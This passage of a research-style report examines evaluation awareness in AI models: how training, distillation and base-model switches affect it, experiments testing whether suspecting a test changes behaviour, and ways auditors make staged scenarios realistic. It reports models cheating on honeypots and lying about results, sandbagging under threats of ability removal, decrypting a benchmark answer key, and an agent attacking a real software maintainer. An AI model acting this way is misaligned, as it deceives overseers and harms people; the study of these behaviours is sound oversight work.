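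Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, provides a documented example of a product built this way. In March 2026 it released a coding model called Composer 2. Users then spotted references to Kimi, and Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an earlier version of the model that Neo Research tested. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that Cursor did this because it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and Cursor's own training used the rest. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, described that training as continued pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in a statement quoted by Dataconomy.

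Before the disclosure, an outside auditor of Cursor's product could not have known which base model's results to look up. Knowing the base model helps only partly, because Neo Research's score is for a later Kimi model and Cursor's training was heavy enough to change a good deal. Cursor's Lee Robinson cited that training as the reason Composer 2's evaluation results are "very different" from Kimi's. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of Composer 2's own evaluation awareness.

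### What further training changes

Researchers need checkpoints from several stages of a model's training to see how training affects this ability. Most of the evidence comes from the OLMo 3 family because its developer has released checkpoints from every stage.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* applied its probe to OLMo 3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights at four stages: the pretrained checkpoint, the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples), the model after preference training, and the final reasoning model. The probe looks for a direction in the activations that separates tests from real use. In the pretrained checkpoints, it already separated MASK questions from real users' prompts to some degree. The separation clearly improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same.

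The researchers also checked whether the direction changed between training stages, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was at least 0.998 between any two of the three later stages, an angle of less than 4 degrees. It was 0.72 between the pretrained checkpoint and the later stages for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one, or about 44 and 34 degrees. Supervised fine-tuning therefore changed the representation substantially, and later training barely changed it further.

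The models' written output was less stable. The table shows the share of answers to MASK questions in which the judge found even a weak sign of awareness.

| Stage | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained checkpoint | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

In the larger model, the share nearly doubled between supervised fine-tuning and the final version, while the direction barely changed. Pushing the activations along that direction also affected the text more strongly at each successive stage.

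This supports the idea that the sensitivity survives a product maker's fine-tuning. A product maker normally starts from a finished model, so its own training comes after all of these stages. If the developer's preference training and reasoning training barely changed the direction, fine-tuning on a few thousand refund conversations probably won't erase it either.

This does not prove that products inherit the sensitivity. OLMo's developer trained on a broad mix of material, but a product maker may train on one narrow task, or far more heavily than a light fine-tune, as Cursor did. The probe may partly detect the format of benchmark questions, as Devbunova showed for a similar probe. The study also did not include conversations full of tools and customer records, and a stable direction does not establish how often a model will suspect a test in them.

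Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, tracked verbalised awareness across training in the same model family, using prompts closer to a safety audit. They collected eight answers to each of 444 harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and agentic misuse scenarios. At the end of pretraining, the model mentioned a test in only about 1.2% of its written reasoning. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after preference training and rose again during reinforcement learning.

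Studies of OLMo found different effects of preference training on verbalised awareness. Bharadwaj and Kirk found a sharp drop, the table above shows a small drop for one model and a small rise for the other, and Feng and colleagues found almost no change. Different prompts may explain this. All three found more verbalised awareness after reinforcement learning than after preference training.

A maker's training can also remove a model's remarks about being tested and leave the sensitivity. This might happen by accident, for instance if the maker trains on examples with short, businesslike reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a deliberate case, the § version of Qwen. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the original model noted that it was looking at a test question in 43% of its outputs. After the training that figure was 20%, yet the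 model added the § sign to nearly every answer. It reacted much less to harmful requests. On HarmBench the original had mentioned an intention to evaluate 14% of the time, but the trained version added the sign to only 5% of answers unless the system prompt announced an evaluation.

### Distilling one model into another

A distilled model may learn to recognize tests in two ways. It usually starts as a pretrained model, which may already distinguish tests from real use. It then learns from a teacher model's text, which may contain remarks about being tested.

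*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) offers indirect evidence that distillation preserves what the student model already represents. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four pretrained checkpoints from the Qwen and Llama families. He then applied each probe, without retraining it, to two successors of the same checkpoint: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the checkpoint on about 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model.

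The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.03 on the main test set and dropped by at most 0.015 on a second set. Such a turn need not matter much, because if turning were the only effect, a probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 0.82 at 35 degrees. In the distilled models, the probes kept between 0.88 and 0.98 of the separation.

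This study concerns harmful requests rather than test recognition. It shows that the student kept its own representation, but doesn't show that anything passed to it from the teacher. The probes also responded partly to the appearance of harm, flagging 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Probes for test recognition did worse on the § version of Qwen, though they may have been weak to begin with.

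The evidence for the teacher's contribution is more direct. OLMo's supervised fine-tuning is a kind of distillation, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example answers. Bharadwaj and Kirk examined 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in both the fine-tuning and preference data. DeepSeek-R1's answers mentioned a possible test in 21% of cases. In the preference data, the preferred answers, from a mid-sized Qwen model, mentioned one in 8% of cases, and the rejected answers, from a very small Qwen model, in 1.6%.

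Bharadwaj and Kirk conclude that the student probably learned the habit from R1's examples. The habit declined after preference training, even though the preferred answers mentioned tests more often than the rejected ones. Their explanation is that only 8% of the preferred answers did so, well below the rate the student had learned from R1. Neither explanation comes from a controlled experiment, such as training a second student on R1's answers with the remarks removed and comparing the two students.

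Removing training examples that mention tests might not be enough. *Imprinting* (2026) examined whether a student model picks up its teacher's character from answers to ordinary science and reasoning questions. The researchers used three versions of a teacher, one inclined to accept harmful requests, one inclined to avoid them and one unmodified. All three answered the same questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers, so the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They report that distillation can still shift the student's behaviour. If suspicion of tests spreads the same way, a maker could pass it on through examples that never mention a test. Nobody appears to have run this experiment for evaluation awareness.

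The shop's software company might save money through distillation, by having a large model write thousands of example refund conversations and training a small model on them. The small model would not inherit all of the large one's knowledge of benchmarks, but it might well pick up the large model's phrasing, including the occasional remark that a customer's story looks made up.

### Where the ability comes from

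The causes of this sensitivity matter to a product maker because its own training may add to them. The three main candidates are text about evaluations, reinforcement learning and model size.

Pretraining data includes papers about benchmarks, published test questions and long online discussions of how to catch a misbehaving model. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposed leaving such material out. One objection is that a model trained without it would be less useful as a research assistant. The essay suggested that developers could first check the filtered model for safety and then teach it the subject.

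*Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* describes an experiment showing that text alone can have this effect. Researchers continued pretraining a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model on invented documents, which claimed that evaluators like Python code with type hints (notes specifying what kind of data each part handles) and ordinary users like simple code. The model then used type hints more often when told it was in an evaluation, although no further training rewarded this. A product's maker that continues pretraining on its own files could produce the same effect on a small scale if those files describe how its testers score the agent.

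Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well, seems to turn this knowledge into a habit. OpenAI studied a stretch of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were about alignment. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero, but the wider habit of metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a scenario where reasoning length hardly changed. OpenAI suggests that thinking about how a task is scored helps a model score well on many tasks.

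Later alignment training had mixed effects. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs in a scenario about falsifying logs, barely changed in the impossible coding task, and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a scenario that gave the model a reason to underperform. OpenAI could not yet say whether the drop in the first scenario meant the model had stopped thinking about its graders or had only stopped writing about them.

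Other developers' models show a similar rise. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose verbalised awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. Filtering the training data may not prevent it. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher described a small training run in which the team removed every example that mentioned a test, and awareness rose anyway. The increase does not continue indefinitely, however. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that metagaming rose across successive versions of o3 but was no higher in GPT-5.5 than in a late o3 checkpoint.

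For products, this makes reinforcement learning by the maker the hardest case to predict. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained its later model, Composer 2.5, inside its own harness. This training might lead the model to treat everything in the harness as normal work, or it might teach the model to associate the harness with being scored. Finding out which would require measuring the product itself.

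The third candidate is size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion weights and found that awareness grew predictably with size. Larger models also seem to use different clues. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) asked six small models to say whether a prompt was a test and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion weights, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details. In those with roughly 8 to 14 billion, about 60% did, and about 35% involved remembering a benchmark or working out what the prompt was for.

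Singh and Chaudhary then rewrote 200 prompts that the models had confidently called tests, removing the telltale wording. This changed the verdict to "real use" for 59.5% of prompts with the small Phi-3 model and 48% with the medium one. A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, and all six models are tiny by current standards. But if the pattern holds, a small distilled model in the shop's agent might classify a customer's neatly numbered complaint as a test, while a large model would rely more on whether the story made sense, so better formatting would help an auditor less with the large model.

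Model size can't fully explain evaluation awareness. OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 have versions of the same size with the same earlier training, and these differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. Bharadwaj and Kirk note that verbalised awareness roughly doubled from OLMo 3 to OLMo 3.1.

### When a product switches models

Products change models often, and not only for technical reasons. In *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, Faisal (2026) reports that Cursor told two committees of the US Congress it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the two companies have been working together on the Grok models. When a product changes models, a customer might notice only that the coding assistant feels a little different.

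After a product switches base models, earlier measurements of its evaluation awareness no longer describe it, even if the harness is unchanged. Neo Research's scores of 60% and 17% show how much two models can differ on the same test. A small update can matter too, as OLMo 3.1 shows. Moonshot's newest model is an update of this kind. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which had come out three months before.

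Auditors may also need to replace their tools when a product's base model changes. Li and colleagues found that the questions that best reveal whether one model family can sort transcripts do not work equally well on another. Probes sometimes still work after further training of the same model, but Tsatsos cites earlier work in which a similar direction did not work on models built from a different pretrained checkpoint. Staged conversations that the old model treated as real may also contain clues that the new one detects.

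If nobody measures evaluation awareness again after a product switches base models, the switch can look like a safety improvement. Suppose, as before, that a shop's agent pays 10% of fraudulent refund requests when it doesn't suspect a test, and none when it does. The old model suspects a test in 17% of the auditor's conversations, so the auditor finds wrongful refunds in 8.3% of them. The new model suspects a test in 60%, and the figure falls to 4.0%. If both models suspect a test in 5% of real fraud attempts, the shop loses money on 9.5% of those attempts both before and after the switch.

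## Does noticing a test change what the agent does?

Recognising a test biases an audit only if the agent's behaviour depends on that recognition. In the example of the shop that switched base models, the audit was misleading because the agent never paid a wrongful refund when it suspected a test. If the agent had recognised every staged conversation but handled it like any other, the audit would have been accurate. OpenAI similarly regards metagaming as harmless in itself but necessary for a model to get around monitoring.

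Whether noticing a test changes a model's behaviour varies by model, by test and by how researchers check. The experiments below studied models on their own or in the researchers' test environments, not in third-party products.

### The possible directions of bias

Suppose an agent does something wrong at rate u when it does not suspect a test, and at rate s when it does. It suspects a test in a share d of the auditor's conversations and in a share f of comparable real ones. Then

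rate in the audit = d × s + (1 − d) × u

rate in real use = f × s + (1 − f) × u

and subtracting the first line from the second gives

gap = (d − f) × (u − s)

In the earlier example of false alarms, s was zero and u was 10%. The gap disappears if the agent suspects real customers as often as auditors (d = f), or if suspicion doesn't change what it does (u = s). The table shows four cases for an agent that suspects a test in 90% of staged conversations and 5% of real ones. The rates are invented.

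| Effect of suspicion | What the auditor counts | Without suspicion | With suspicion | Audit result | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves better when watched | Wrongful refunds | 10% | 2% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Behaves worse because nothing seems real | Wrongful refunds | 10% | 25% | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Underperforms on purpose | Hacking tasks solved | 60% | 20% | 24% | 58% |
| No change | Wrongful refunds | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

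An audit that overstates misconduct can lead a buyer to reject the better of two products, or a maker to fix a fault that customers never encounter.

Comparing transcripts that mention a test with those that don't won't reveal s and u, because a blatant fraud attempt both makes the agent more likely to suspect a test and gives it a better reason to refuse. Researchers therefore try to change the agent's suspicion without changing the request.

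### Announcing the test

The simplest way to find out whether noticing a test changes an agent's behaviour is to run the same task with and without a sentence saying that it is a test. In November, the researcher peralice did this with a honeypot, a staged environment that gives a model a tempting chance to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). When the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour," Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34% without the sentence. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

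If the line convinced Fable 5.2 completely, 7% is its cheating rate under suspicion. Its rate without suspicion is then at least 34%, and higher if the model already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line. If it suspected one in 30% of those runs, for example, its cheating rate in the remaining 70% would be about 46%.

The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls all of it very tentative. Such runs are expensive, so the comparison covers only one line, chosen as the most telling from an earlier set of experiments. The post was first called "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid". Peralice changed the title after a comment by Tim Hua, a researcher whose test-sensitive models are discussed below, and expressed doubt that the original was true.

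Other results in the post also make it hard to describe Fable 5.2 as honest only when watched. On an unfinished benchmark of honeypots from peralice's group, it cheated in about 10% of runs on average and almost never in most environments, while Claude Opus 5.5, the next best, cheated in about 30%. Closer reading showed that in some runs that had looked like grading errors, Fable 5.2 had lied by reporting slightly different numbers from those in its own code. It also cheated on a task from the public benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 that had exploitable flaws but was not a honeypot. peralice thinks Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that only one specific kind of exploit has become much rarer.

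The added line may also have worked partly as an instruction. A model that reads that someone is measuring its behaviour learns both that it may be in a test and that someone cares how it does the work. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a post from the security company Dreadnode, shows that plain instructions can have a large effect. It tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under three prompts, and people or software audited each of the 1,518 runs for cheating. An explicit warning with a list of forbidden methods lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, a drop about as large as Fable 5.2's, even though every prompt presented the task as a challenge to solve. Four of the models cheated more after the warning. To separate the two explanations, peralice's experiment would need a third version with a line such as "the customer will review how you did this work", which asks for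 care but does not mention a test.

Subtler cues seem to matter less. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied many features of staged environments and measured how each changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. One feature was a tag for private reasoning that appears in several well-known alignment tests. Many researchers suspect models have learned to act differently when they see it. The tag very probably had a small effect on the most capable quarter of the models.

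The same study bears on the worry that models misbehave because nothing seems to be at stake. It varied how effective the model's actions would be, which also had little influence on unsanctioned behaviour. The models may have missed the cues about effectiveness, which were harder to notice than the goal conflicts and threats that the prompts often described over several paragraphs. Still, the result is some evidence that the story in the prompt drives misconduct more than a calculation of consequences does.

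### Getting a model to fail on purpose

Announcing a test can also lower a model's capability score if the model has a reason to score low. *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) measured how large this effect can be in three older models. Each model worked in a simulated file system with a file of questions and a documentation file, which it read in every trial. The documentation had three versions. The control version said that low scores would lead developers to remove some of the model's abilities, and the plain warning said that high scores would. For the optimised warning, another model rewrote the plain one up to ten times to find the text that reduced accuracy the most.

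| Model and test | Control | Plain warning | Optimised warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, arithmetic | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU exam questions | 81.8% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, arithmetic | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, programming | 87.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, programming | 86.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% |

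Plainly warning the models that they were in a test and how a high score would harm them changed almost nothing. The optimised versions of the warning added invented testimony from copies of the model that had supposedly lost their abilities, along with technical-sounding threats and urgent deadlines. The large drops therefore show how much these models would lower their scores under heavy pressure, which an ordinary audit does not apply. They are little evidence of what a model does when it merely notices that an order number looks fake.

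Chaudhary examined GPT-4o-mini's reasoning under the optimised warning on the MMLU questions it had answered correctly under the control version. In 78% of cases, the reasoning showed an intention to underperform, but the model still gave the correct answer. In one example, it wrote that it would choose B to protect itself, then submitted A, which was correct. An auditor who counted such reasoning as sandbagging would have overestimated the amount of sandbagging severalfold.

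### The awareness score for Claude Mythos 5.2

Developers can look inside their own models, and Anthropic now publishes a score that is meant to capture whether awareness affects behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives at it. An investigator with interpretability tools, which read information from the model's activations, goes through each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then gives the transcript a score from 1 to 10:

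- 1 means that the readouts contain no sign that the model treats the situation as a test.
- 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak, or that the sign is there but has no connection to anything the model does.
- 6 or higher means that the readouts connect the sign to a concrete choice or action.

Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

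By this definition, even a score of 6 requires awareness to shape a choice, which goes beyond recognising the test. But cheema objects that the card doesn't report the effect's direction or size. In one transcript the model might refuse a request it would otherwise have granted, and in another it might add a remark about the odd scenario, yet both would count equally towards the 43%. cheema also criticises the wording and incomplete reporting of the results, which leave it unclear how common awareness was in the audit.

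The judge also has to infer whether an internal sign of suspicion led to a cautious action, without a comparison run that removes the suspicion.

Anthropic has tested other models while suppressing their internal representations of evaluation awareness. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on these runs, which included automated audits, tests of deception and a test of biology knowledge. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has a similar section. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did and that its internal representations largely separated tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

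According to cheema, Anthropic trains Claude on guidelines that allow the model to say it suspects a test but ask it to behave the same either way. By that standard, the difference between u and s matters more than the 43%, and a model could score high on awareness and still pass.

### Steering

To suppress a model's suspicion from inside, researchers use steering. They take a direction like the one a linear probe uses and push the model along it while it works:

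a′ = a + c × d

Here a is the model's list of activations, d is the direction, and c sets how far to move the activations along it. In the earlier two-number probe example, the direction was (0.6, 0.8), and a prompt with activations (2, 1) scored 2.0, which the probe classified as a test. Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) changes the activations to (5, 5), which score 7.0, so the probe now classifies the prompt as real use. A negative c lowers the score instead.

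*Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a Microsoft project, applied this idea to several open reasoning models, on both realistic and openly hypothetical tasks. In the full paper, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), the researchers edited each model's weights instead of its activations, by adding or subtracting the probe. Changing test awareness changed how the models responded to harmful requests, and the effect differed from model to model. According to the researchers, a model that recognizes a test may either try to pass it or comply more readily because no real harm seems possible.

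Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it was aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that misaligned behaviour rose when the model's developer, Anthropic, steered it away from that awareness, so the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was.

A steering result is only as reliable as the direction used. If the direction also carries information about fiction, formality or danger, steering along it will change those too, and any of them could alter how a model responds to a harmful request. Devbunova's probe, for example, would make a poor steering tool because it had mostly learned the layout of benchmark questions. A fair test compares the result with steering of equal strength in random directions. Strong steering can also make a model less coherent, which an auditor might mistake for misconduct.

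It may also be a mistake to suppress evaluation awareness as a single quantity. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the remarks that Qwen3-32B, an open model, made about tests while answering the FORTRESS safety prompts. Some remarks assumed that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and others assumed a test of its boundaries. The model complied more often when it assumed a test of ability, by 24 to 46 percentage points depending on how the researchers had steered it. Part of that difference may come from the requests, since a more harmful one naturally suggests a test of boundaries. Suspecting a test could therefore make an agent more or less compliant, and a steering vector could raise or lower compliance depending on which kind of suspicion it suppressed more.

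### Editing the reasoning

When a model reasons in text before answering, researchers can also intervene in its reasoning by adding or deleting a sentence about being tested, then letting the model continue from there.

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) did this with eight open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions, and compared answers to the same prompt in three ways:

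- They ran each prompt ten times without interfering and compared the runs that mentioned a test with those that did not.
- They inserted a sentence about being evaluated, either at the start of the reasoning or about a third of the way through. As a control they inserted a sentence in which the model reflected on its thinking but did not mention evaluation.
- They cut the reasoning off just before the first mention of a test and had the model continue, up to 20 times, until it finished without one.

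The effect sizes here are Cohen's ω, which measures how far two sets of answers differ. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Inserting sentences a third of the way through had almost no effect (0.06 at most), and removing the model's own remarks had a small one (0.12 at most). In the runs without interference, the share of each answer changed by no more than 3.7 percentage points, mainly on the safety benchmark. Answers on the alignment benchmark did not change under any condition.

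An inserted sentence had more effect at the start of the reasoning than later on. On political questions, inserting it at the start moved 11.3% of answers towards taking no side, while inserting the same kind of sentence later moved almost none. Knecht and colleagues infer that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, so the mention does not cause the decision.

Some models changed more than the averages suggest. A sentence about evaluation moved GPT-OSS-120b's political answers 26.1 percentage points to the left, while other models became more neutral, so the shifts partly cancelled out. Most of the effect on safety came from Qwen3-32B. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* used the same model, so the strong reaction it found to the two kinds of suspicion may be unusual.

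The safety and alignment benchmarks also left little room for improvement because the models rarely misbehaved on them. If a model gives an unsafe answer to 3% of prompts, suspecting a test can lower that rate by at most three percentage points. Fable 5.2 had much more room to improve in peralice's honeypot, where it cheated in 34% of runs. None of the four benchmarks involved a long task with tools.

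Other researchers have found larger effects. Bharadwaj summarises work by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which concluded that newer open-weight models' remarks about tests inflate their measured safety. Knecht and colleagues reply that the causal part of that work covers only Kimi K2.5 on the FORTRESS benchmark. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that covert behaviour became more common after researchers removed reasoning that showed awareness of a test.

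Chaudhary's experiment looks like the strongest contrary result. In 2,419 cases where a model had failed on purpose, Chaudhary replaced the model's reasoning with the reasoning it had produced in the control version, and the correct answer returned in over 99% of them. But the replacement reasoning had already led to the correct answer once and usually contained the calculation. The swap therefore shows that these models answer in line with their reasoning, not that a belief about being tested changed the answer on its own, which is the effect Knecht and colleagues were trying to isolate.

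### Models trained to react to tests

Deleting a model's remark about being tested may not remove its suspicion. Knecht and colleagues saw signs of this, since the models often mentioned the test again after a deletion, and many attempts reached the limit of 20. To find out how much suspicion remains, researchers need a model whose behaviour reveals it even when the model doesn't mention the test.

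Tim Hua and colleagues built such models to study whether steering can make a test-aware model act as if it were unaware. In a short project, UK AISI used one of them, a Nemotron model trained on invented documents saying that evaluators like type hints in Python code. The prompts told the model whether it was in a test or in real use. With reasoning on, it used type hints in about 70% of answers in tests and 12% in real use, while the original Nemotron used them in 11% or 12% in both. In nearly all of the additional test answers with type hints, the model explicitly mentioned being evaluated.

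The researcher then discarded answers that mentioned the evaluation and sampled new ones until the remark was gone. If the remark itself had caused the model to add type hints, they should have dropped back to around 10% of these new answers. They appeared in about half, which would bring the overall rate to roughly 40%. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the rate in tests was only about 25%. Some of the suspicion's influence seems to have remained in the reasoning even without the remark, for example through a mention of professional coding standards.

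Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, ran a similar experiment on two models with the type-hint habit. After they removed every detectable remark about evaluation, the Nemotron model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in real use. For a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the difference was 65.3 points.

These numbers vary too much for any one of them to serve as a general correction. The UK AISI project found that its results were sensitive to prompt wording, and most alternative wordings produced much less awareness. The researchers also deliberately made the models' behavior depend on suspicion, so the models show that unverbalized suspicion can affect behavior, but not that it does so in an ordinary model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also acknowledges that a model that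 marks its suspicion with a § sign in its output is still revealing it.

The trained models help explain the conflict between the steering and editing results. Steering is meant to change what the model represents, while editing changes what it has written. If suspicion affects behaviour mainly through something other than the written text, deleting a sentence will have little effect even in a model whose behaviour depends heavily on suspicion, and adding one may not convince a model that sees no other sign of a test. The small effects that Knecht and colleagues found are therefore good evidence that written remarks about being tested have little influence on behaviour, but weaker evidence that the suspicion itself has little influence.

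The model's age also matters. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted very differently to the same line, and most of the editing experiments used models older than either.

The system prompt can also affect whether a model suspects a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open-weight models almost never mentioned being tested in agentic misalignment scenarios. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. The furniture shop's system prompt probably contains no such instructions, so its agent might be less suspicious of being tested than a researcher's test of the same model would suggest.

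The software company behind that agent could check directly whether noticing a test changes what the agent does. It controls the system prompt, so it could run the same staged refund requests three times: with the prompt unchanged, with an added line announcing a test, and with an added line that only asks for care. An outside auditor can only put the announcement in the customer's message. This is a worse experiment because a customer who writes "this is a test" while asking for a refund on a stranger's order is suspicious for other reasons.

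### Recognition that raised a capability score

Claude Opus 4.6 did better on BrowseComp, a set of web-search questions, because it twice recognised the test and decrypted the answer key. The Decoder describes one of the two cases. The model worked through a list of known benchmarks and ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. It then used sub-agents, copies of itself with narrower tasks, to find BrowseComp and learn how its makers had protected the answers. The encryption method and password were in public code, and the model wrote its own program to apply them. Its web tool could not open the encrypted file, so it found another copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

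In March 2026 Anthropic corrected the published scores after an improved check for cheating, which flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent set-up. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and ran those 11 problems again. The model still solved eight, and losing the other three lowered its score on the 1,266 problems from 86.81% to 86.57%. At most two of the 11 flagged solutions were the decryptions, so most must have come about in another way, such as through answers that people had posted online.

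The correction was tiny, but the case shows a kind of bias that no row of the table quite covers. The model found a shortcut that exists only in tests, since a real customer's question has no encrypted answer key. It did not hide an ability or become more cautious. The uncorrected score slightly overstated the model's search ability. The method might matter more to a buyer worried about agents that go beyond their task, because a model could also use it on a company's protected files.

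### An attack on a real target

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute. Its account makes it harder to accept a developer's suggestion that an agent behaved badly in a test because it knew nothing was real. Claude Mythos 5 had internet access, and its safeguards against cyber misuse were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

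The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, being told this should have made attacks rarer, but the attack rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. The model may not have believed that the target was real, since a tester can write anything in a prompt. But the replay provides no evidence that the model believed it was in a simulation, and a developer would need such evidence to blame the attack on that belief.

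Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or they may have held back because they suspected a test.

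## How can auditors make staged scenarios look like real use?

If an auditor can't tell whether an agent is behaving well or is only being cautious because it suspects a test, the auditor can try to remove the details that reveal the test. How well this works depends on what makes the agent suspicious.

Souly and colleagues distinguish between task-driven awareness, which comes from what the model has to do, and environment-driven awareness, which comes from flaws in the simulated surroundings. If an auditor asks the furniture shop's agent for a refund on a stranger's order, the request itself may look like a test. An order number like 12345 is a flaw in the surroundings. The auditor can change the order number but can't remove the request without removing the test.

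Researchers developed the methods below mainly for coding agents. The results come from tests of models in simulated settings or in their developers' own harnesses, not in third-party products.

### Separating the task from its surroundings

Souly and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. In one kind of scenario, the model had to help make another model less inclined to preserve itself. The researchers varied the purpose and method of the research, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether a user was present. They found no confirmed sabotage. This result is reassuring only if the models would have behaved the same way in real work.

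They tested how convincing their imitation of Claude Code was by keeping the task the same and changing only the surroundings. They took real Claude Code sessions from their own institute, had a model summarise what each user wanted, and staged the same tasks in the imitation. Then they showed models one real and one staged session and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, the preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

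Writing style may have affected this result. The real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judge saw staged sessions it had produced itself. Li and colleagues later found that Opus 4.5's prose makes a transcript look real to many judges, so that style could have hidden some flaws in the staging.

The sabotage scenarios ran in the same imitation as the ordinary tasks, yet every model identified them as tests more often. The models' explanations often mentioned the high stakes and sensitive subject. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet give models such tasks in real use. An auditor of a customer-service agent has an easier job, since real people try to claim refunds on other people's orders.

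The researchers also had to decide how to count suspicion. In Petri, the auditor model can rewind the conversation when the target refuses or mentions a test, and try a different approach. One audit can therefore contain several branches, and the target usually appears least suspicious in the last one. Souly and colleagues reported suspicion separately for the last branch, for any branch, and as an average over branches. They warn that the last branch may look clean only because the auditor failed to notice the target's suspicion.

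### Supplying real prompts, tools and code

In an ordinary Petri audit, the auditor model invents the system prompt, the tools and any code the target works on. Kissane and colleagues instead gave the auditor a folder of real ones, with an index and search tools. The auditor could copy a system prompt from the folder or adapt it to the scenario.

They tried this on five scenarios about reward hacking, which here means tampering with a test instead of fixing the code. Each scenario gave the target a program with a real bug, a test that no fix could satisfy, and an instruction not to change the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and target. Across 50 audits, the average realism win rate, or how often the judge mistook the staged session for the real one, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Guessing would give about 50%.

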